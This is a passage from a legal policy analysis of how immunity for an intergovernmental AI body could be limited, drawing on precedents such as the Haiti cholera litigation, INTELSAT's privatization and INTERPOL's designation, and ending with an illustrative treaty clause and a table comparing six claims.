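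Keeping title mainly protects the state that keeps it. That state could take its property back if the organization dissolved or broke the rules, and the organization could not sell or pledge it. Creditors might be worse off if the US kept title, because private creditors generally cannot seize US government property. If France owned the chips instead, they would have the restrictive immunity of a foreign state's property, which is roughly what the example body would have had anyway.

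Some agreements also protect property that an organization holds but does not own, as Switzerland's agreement with the Bank for International Settlements does. A state that wants to keep title should check that the host-state agreement has no such wording.

Getting the property back could be difficult too. A state that owned weights stored in Geneva would need permission to enter the premises and could not be sure the organization had deleted every copy. The state should keep its own copy, and the license should include an express waiver of immunity for the return of the property.

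### Writing exceptions into the charter

A charter can exclude certain claims from immunity no matter who brings them, even if the person suing never had a contract with the organization. In *Jam*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a founding charter can restrict the Immunities Act's protections as well as expand them.

The agreement between the UK and the European Forest Institute has exceptions to immunity for vehicle accidents and some arbitration awards, which would cover very little of what an AI developer does. The World Bank's charters are more general. The charter of the International Development Association, the part of the bank that lends to the poorest countries, allows lawsuits in member states where the association has an office. Ford (1977) designated the association under the Immunities Act in *Executive Order 11966*, adding that the designation "shall not affect in any way"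 that article of its charter. An AI body's designation order should include an equivalent sentence, so that nobody can argue that the order restored immunity given up in the charter.

General wording is risky, however, because the federal appeals court in Washington interprets clauses like the association's narrowly. A charter that specifically allows claims for unpaid contracts, bodily injury and death would leave judges less room to interpret it narrowly.

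If a charter lists specific exceptions to immunity, courts may treat the list as complete. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit applied the principle that expressly mentioning one exception excludes all others. If an AI charter allowed claims for "death and injury", a company hacked by the organization's agents or a person falsely called a criminal by its chatbot might have no claim. The drafters would have to anticipate such harms or add a fallback for claims they had not foreseen.

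### Waiving immunity in contracts and loans

The Immunities Act lets an organization waive its immunity from suit "by the terms of any contract", so a supplier or lender can obtain a waiver before any dispute arises. The UN convention is less helpful because it refers to a waiver "in any particular case" and does not let a waiver cover seizure.

The waiver has to mention immunity. In *LaVenture v. United Nations*, a 2018 ruling published by FindLaw, cholera victims from Haiti argued that the UN had waived its immunity in two reports from the 1990s that accepted "liability" for damage by peacekeepers. The court disagreed because the reports referred to liability before claims commissions and internal UN procedures. It also refused to let the victims search the UN's internal discussions for a waiver. A contract in which the example body "accepts responsibility" for its debts could likewise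 fail to waive its immunity.

A lender should ask for separate waivers of immunity from suit, from seizure before judgment and from seizure after judgment. It should also ask for proof that the person signing has authority to waive, since the European Space Agency later described one of its promises to go to court as a mistake. In the example, the lender's loan agreement is with the developer, so it does not bind the body. The lender would have to withhold approval of the transfer of the 10,000 chips until the body itself signed a waiver.

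A contract cannot remove every protection. The Immunities Act allows express waivers of immunity from suit and search, but has no similar wording for confiscation or archives. A contractual waiver also does not help the author or the bereaved family, who have no chance to negotiate with the organization.

### Naming a regulator

ITER's Article 14, which binds the fusion project to French safety law, is the best existing text for this purpose, but it works only if the host country has a suitable law. The U.S. Congress dealt with a similar problem when it pressed two intergovernmental satellite organizations, INTELSAT and Inmarsat, to become private companies. The *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act*, or ORBIT Act (U.S. Congress, 2000), required each successor company to be under the jurisdiction of a country with "effective laws and regulations"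 to secure competition in telecommunications. An AI charter could similarly require the body to keep its models only in countries that have a licensing law and an agency able to enforce it.

If INTELSAT privatized in a way that harmed competition, the ORBIT Act also required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, to limit or refuse permission for companies under US jurisdiction to use INTELSAT's satellites for certain services. A regulator with similar power over an AI body's customers could forbid American companies to use a model until the body allowed an inspection, without having to overcome the body's immunity.

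Governments may exempt themselves from such a rule. The FCC could not impose a restriction likely to cut off services that national security agencies needed, and a defense ministry that relied on the body's models would probably ask for the same exemption. The other members might also object to a single national regulator, for reasons that apply to limits in general.

### Claims tribunals, insurance and the Haiti cholera cases

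A charter can also give injured people a hearing outside national courts. Section 29 of the UN convention is meant to do this for private-law disputes, and the cholera epidemic in Haiti was its hardest test.

Haiti's cholera epidemic began in October 2010 and killed roughly 10,000 people. Victims alleged that the UN had brought in peacekeepers from Nepal, where cholera infections were surging, without testing them for the disease. Sewage from the peacekeepers' base had allegedly reached the Artibonite River, which supplied water to tens of thousands of people. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission, but the UN never set one up. In 2013 it declined to consider the victims' claims, saying they would involve a review of political and policy matters.

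The victims argued in New York that the UN could not ignore section 29 and still claim immunity. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed in August 2016. It found nothing in the convention that made a settlement procedure a condition of immunity, and pointed out that drafters who want a condition usually write "if", "provided that" or "on condition that". The court also held that the victims could not complain that the UN had broken the convention, because no member state had objected. The United States had asked the court to uphold the UN's immunity.

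In December 2016, United Nations Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologized to the Haitian people. According to the UN, he asked for around $400 million over two years for a two-part plan. One part was a package of support for the Haitians most directly affected, which a later UN report describes as "centred on the victims and their families and communities".

Governments did not have to pay, and most gave little or nothing to the plan's trust fund. By the end of 2025, the fund had received $21.9 million and had 56 cents left, according to the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). The US aid agency gave $10 million of the total, while Belize, Grenada and Palau gave $79 each. The fund raised only about 5% of what Ban had requested, though some donors may have supported cholera work in other ways.

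The fund spent its money on health work and on projects in 43 communities, such as repairs to a youth center and a solar-powered grain mill, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *UN Haiti Cholera Response Multi-Partner Trust Fund 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Neither the accounts nor the annual report lists payments to individual victims. People whose relatives had died of cholera had no tribunal to hear their claims and no right to compensation.

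An AI charter would have to improve on section 29 in several ways. It should create the tribunal before the body releases a model, and an outside institution should appoint the judges. The tribunal, not the organization, should decide whether a claim is too political to hear. Members should pay into a compensation fund in advance, because they will have much less reason to be generous after a disaster.

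Insurance is another way to compensate victims. Under a 1978 US law, a person injured by an immune diplomat can sue the diplomat's insurer directly, and the insurer cannot use that immunity as a defense. A similar law for AI organizations would let victims recover damages without seizing the organization's property. But insurers may refuse to cover a catastrophic model failure, or cover only a small part of the possible loss. The organization's members would then have to guarantee the rest.

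The charter could also make immunity conditional on a working tribunal, using the words the New York court looked for. Making all of the organization's immunity conditional would be too severe, since a single late payment to an insurer might expose everything it owned. It would be better to lift immunity only for the claim the tribunal had failed to decide.

### Copies of evidence and access to logs

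A right to sue is much less useful if the organization can withhold the evidence as inviolable archives. The closest existing text on this point is the *International Anti-Bribery and Fair Competition Act* (U.S. Congress, 1998), which removed immunity from legal process for INTELSAT, Inmarsat and their records in cases concerning the organizations' commercial services in the United States.

This would help the family and perhaps the grand jury, but it would be a crude solution for a body that held secret weights, because a court could demand the originals and a careless litigant could leak them. Members might instead accept a clause giving an independent custodian, such as a university or an auditing firm, copies of the training logs and incident reports. The custodian would have to hold the copies in its own right, so that they did not count as the organization's archives.

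Experts for both sides could examine the copies in a secure room and take away notes, but not files. The weights could stay with the organization if it agreed to run the experts' questions through the disputed version of the model.

The arrangement would fail if the organization stopped sending copies when something went wrong, so the transfer should be automatic and the custodian should report any interruption to the members. The collection would also attract thieves, which is a good reason to leave the weights out of it.

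### What a US president can limit alone

A state that loses the argument over the charter may still be able to impose limits under its own law. Section 288 of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* lets the president withhold, withdraw or attach conditions to any of an organization's protections under the Immunities Act "in the light of the functions performed" by the organization. The president may also revoke the organization's whole designation because of abuse "or for any other reason".

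The United States limited INTERPOL's protections from the start. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Designation of Interpol as a Public International Organization* advised that an organization must show a particular need for protection, and that the president could grant INTERPOL only what its essential functions in the United States required. INTERPOL had no office or permanent staff there at the time. *Executive Order 12425* (Reagan, 1983) therefore withheld several tax benefits and the protections for property and archives.

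President Clinton adjusted the terms of INTERPOL's immunities in 1995, and *Executive Order 13524* (Obama, 2009) deleted the remaining exceptions. A few weeks later, House members introduced the *INTERPOL Immunities Oversight Act of 2010*, which would have required the president to restore them, but it did not become law.

INTELSAT's terms changed even faster. *Executive Order 11718* (Nixon, 1973) gave it legal capacity and various tax and customs benefits, but left out the Immunities Act's protections from suit and search and its rule on archives. Less than four years later, in January 1977, President Ford revoked that order and gave INTELSAT all the Act's privileges and immunities, backdating the change by eight weeks.

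These orders show that a president can tailor immunity quite precisely, but a limit made this way may not last. A president could grant the example body immunity on condition that it carry insurance and send copies of its logs to a custodian. A later president could drop both conditions with a short order, so permanent limits would require a statute.

Revocation seems to be a weak threat in practice. The U.S. Code lists 11 bodies whose designations presidents have revoked, including the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization and the Lake Ontario Claims Tribunal. Most seem to have already closed or been replaced, which suggests that presidents have used the power mainly to remove outdated designations.

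### How Congress cut back the satellite organizations

In the 1990s, INTELSAT and the maritime organization Inmarsat competed with private companies to sell communications services but had privileges those companies lacked. A 1998 US law removed some of these privileges for a specific type of activity. From May 1, 1999, neither organization had immunity for acts connected with providing commercial telecommunications services "to, from, or within the United States". Congress kept employees' immunity from personal liability and the organizations' immunity for helping with lawful surveillance.

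The law applied "except as required by international agreements" that bound the United States, so INTELSAT could still rely on the immunity promised in its founding and headquarters agreements. Congress told the president to designate which agreements counted and to reduce the remaining privileges as far as those agreements allowed.

The ORBIT Act went further by aiming to turn both organizations into ordinary companies. Its main provisions did the following:

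- They set deadlines for privatization, April 2001 for INTELSAT and July 2000 for Inmarsat.
- They barred the successor companies from inheriting the privileges and immunities of the old organizations.
- They required the successors to sell shares to the public and to become corporations under national law.
- They stopped the two organizations from offering additional services until they had privatized.

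Congress could restrict an international organization's access to the American market, though it could not order the organization to dissolve. The FCC could refuse licenses to organizations and their successors that did not meet the Act's criteria.

The Act also ended COMSAT's immunity as the American participant in INTELSAT and Inmarsat, except when it was following a "specific, written instruction" from the US government. If a court found COMSAT liable for its actions as a participant, it had to pay only a share of the judgment equal to its share of INTELSAT. An AI company that represented the United States in an international body could reasonably have the same terms. It could then follow the government's written instructions without being held liable, but it would have no immunity for actions it took on its own initiative.

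When INTELSAT restructured in 2001, its satellite business went to a private company, Intelsat, Ltd., while a small intergovernmental organization, ITSO, remained to make sure that all countries had access to the service (ITSO, 2026). An AI project could be built this way from the start. Member states would set the rules through an organization with immunity, and a company without immunity would own the chips and weights and deal with customers. Most of the six claims would then be ordinary lawsuits against the company. The members would give up some protection from each other's courts, which may be why few proposals for joint AI bodies take this form.

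### When a cutback breaches a treaty

If no treaty promises an organization immunity, the United States can withdraw the protections of the Immunities Act without breaking any obligation to the other members. The president's power under section 288 covers only the protections "provided for in this subchapter", so a presidential order cannot remove immunity that a self-executing treaty grants separately, and US courts would continue to apply the treaty.

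If the charter promises immunity but is not self-executing, however, a presidential order could let lawsuits go ahead in Virginia while putting the United States in breach of the charter. Congress could override even a self-executing treaty with a clear statute, but this would also be a breach. The other members could protest, start any dispute procedure in the charter, or stop sharing their data and chips.

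The 1998 law avoided a breach by leaving treaty promises intact. The COMSAT provision in the ORBIT Act went further. It applied "notwithstanding any other law or executive agreement", so it overrode agreements the president had made without the Senate's consent. But COMSAT was the United States' own participant in INTELSAT, so the other members had less reason to complain than if Congress had removed INTELSAT's own immunity.

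When joining, a state that may later want limits on the organization's immunity should reserve the right to impose them, much as Italy did with the Food and Agriculture Organization. A charter could give every member the same right, with a notice period of perhaps a year so that the organization could adjust.

### Independence against accountability

In *Jam*, the International Finance Corporation feared that one member's courts could second-guess the other members' decisions. That concern is more serious for an AI body. Suppose the United States wanted the body to stop training a model, but the other 11 members outvoted it. A plaintiff who shared the government's aim could ask an American judge for an injunction, and the judge might halt the training despite the council's vote.

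Evidence rules could do even more damage, because a prosecutor could demand the weights for a minor investigation and an intelligence agency might then copy them. Nobody can reliably take back a stolen model the way an organization can recover wrongly paid damages on appeal. Members that feared this might keep their best models at home, and the joint project would lose much of its value.

But immunity can leave people with a serious claim and nowhere to bring it, as happened to the cholera victims. Most people harmed by an AI model would never have agreed to deal with an immune organization, and might not know that one was running the model. Immunity would also weaken elected governments. A parliament could pass a strict safety law, but its inspectors could not examine the most capable model in the country because an earlier government had ratified the organization's charter. Voters could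 influence the organization only through their country's one vote in twelve on its council.

Limiting immunity by type of claim can satisfy much of both arguments. A court that orders the body to pay its electricity bill learns no secrets and gains no influence over research. The same is true of a court that orders the return of a lender's chips, unless the chips are running something important. These claims seem a poor reason to give any organization absolute immunity.

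Claims over harm caused by a model are harder, because damages can influence an organization almost as much as an injunction. Banning punitive damages and capping the total for each incident would reduce that pressure, but a low cap would leave some victims without full compensation. The members would have to decide how much they valued the organization's independence. A compensation fund paid for by all 12 members would be fairer than leaving victims to bear the shortfall.

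Regulation fits least well, since a regulator exists to influence what the body does. Limiting the regulator's powers to inspection and temporary suspension would prevent the worst abuses, though repeated suspensions could still amount to control. A joint regulator would be safer for the members, but slower and probably less strict.

The charter can also specify who decides what type a claim is. If a member's courts decide, they may treat a political dispute as an injury claim. The charter could let the organization ask an international tribunal to settle the classification quickly, while the national court handles everything else. This would cause some delay, but much less than years of argument about whether an activity is commercial.

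### An illustrative clause

The following text is illustrative and does not come from any treaty. It assumes that the charter otherwise gives the example body absolute immunity.

States can write an agreement that expressly waives the organization's immunity from claims for payment under its contracts, claims for death, injury, property damage or infringement of intellectual property, and claims to enforce rights that others held in equipment before the organization received it. On these claims, a court could award money or possession of equipment, but could not order the organization to train, change, release or withdraw a model. The organization would have to carry liability insurance, and a court could enforce a final judgment against that insurance, equipment in commercial use and any equipment the judgment awards, but not against model weights. An independent custodian would hold, in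 its own right, current copies of training records and logs. These copies would not count as archives, and courts and criminal investigators could examine them under the custodian's supervision. A regulator named in the annex could inspect the organization's models, with or without notice, and suspend their use for up to 90 days, and the agreement would expressly waive immunity from search for this purpose. An independent tribunal would hear any claim of harm that no national court can hear, and the organization would be immune from such a claim only if the tribunal decided it within two years.

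Paragraph 1 uses the words "expressly waives" because US courts do not accept an implied waiver by an international organization. A waiver also removes the need to prove that the claim is based on commercial activity in the United States, which could save the family years of litigation. "Rights in equipment that existed before" covers the lender's lien, which the body never agreed to. "Infringement of intellectual property" lets the author sue over copies the body makes. The president's designation order should preserve the whole article, as Ford's order did for the International Development Association.

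Paragraph 2 protects the members' joint decisions. A court "may award money or possession of equipment", which is what most claimants need, and the second sentence stops it from taking over the research program. But this also means the author can't obtain an order to delete a model that contains her novel.

In paragraph 3, "final judgment" prevents a creditor from freezing equipment on an allegation alone. "Equipment in commercial use" excludes research machines, but "any equipment the judgment awards" lets the lender recover its chips even if the body uses them only for research. The exception for model weights prevents their sale to the highest bidder. The members would have to fill in the amount of insurance.

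In paragraph 4, the phrases "in its own right" and "not archives" are meant to keep the copies outside the organization's inviolability. The word "current" requires the organization to keep sending updated copies. The phrase "under the custodian's supervision" allows the files to be examined without letting either side take them away.

Paragraph 5 names the regulator in an annex because members can usually amend an annex more easily than a charter, and they may later want to replace a national agency with a joint one. The phrase "with or without notice" allows surprise visits. Because of the 90-day limit, the regulator must persuade the members if it wants a permanent ban. The separate waiver of immunity from search matters in Virginia, where a waiver of immunity from suit would not let inspectors in.

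Paragraph 6 provides a fallback for harms that the drafters did not foresee and for people such as the family in Kenya, whose claim may have too little connection with any member's courts. The court in *Georges* would recognize the words "on condition that" as making immunity conditional. If the tribunal failed to act, the body would lose its immunity from that claim only. The claimant would still need a court with jurisdiction, so the paragraph would help a hacked company in Virginia more than the family in Kenya.

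### The six claims under three designs

The table applies if the president has validly designated the example body, any treaty immunity is self-executing, and the body refuses every request for a voluntary waiver. It covers only claims against the body and its assets, though claimants may also have rights against the developer.

| Claim | US default immunity | Absolute immunity of the UN type | Illustrative clause |
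|---|---|---|---|
| Author's copyright suit | Can probably seek damages for copies the body makes in Virginia to sell access; an order to delete the model is doubtful | No suit | Damages for the body's own copying, but no deletion |
| Family's wrongful-death suit | Can probably proceed if the core of the claim is the sale of access in the United States; the logs may be unavailable | No suit; the family can only ask for a settlement procedure | Suit for damages, with logs from the custodian and insurance to pay |
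| Electricity supplier's $40 million | Can sue, and can probably seize chips that used the power to serve customers | No suit and no seizure | Can sue and seize equipment in commercial use |
| Grand jury's subpoena for logs | The body can probably refuse | The body can refuse | Investigators examine the custodian's copies |
| Lender's lien on 10,000 chips | Can probably recover chips in commercial use, but not chips used only for research | The lien survives, but the lender cannot enforce it | Can recover the chips after a final judgment, whatever their use |
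| Regulator's inspection | No entry without consent; the regulator can test the model as a customer | No entry without consent; the regulator can test the model as a customer | The regulator in the annex can inspect and suspend use |

If the body had only the US default immunity, negotiators who could not get the whole clause should keep the provisions for the custodian and the inspections. American courts would hear most money claims anyway, but current US law offers no reliable way to obtain the logs or get an inspector in. If the other members insisted on absolute immunity, the waiver in paragraph 1 would matter most, because without it the family would have no court to go to.
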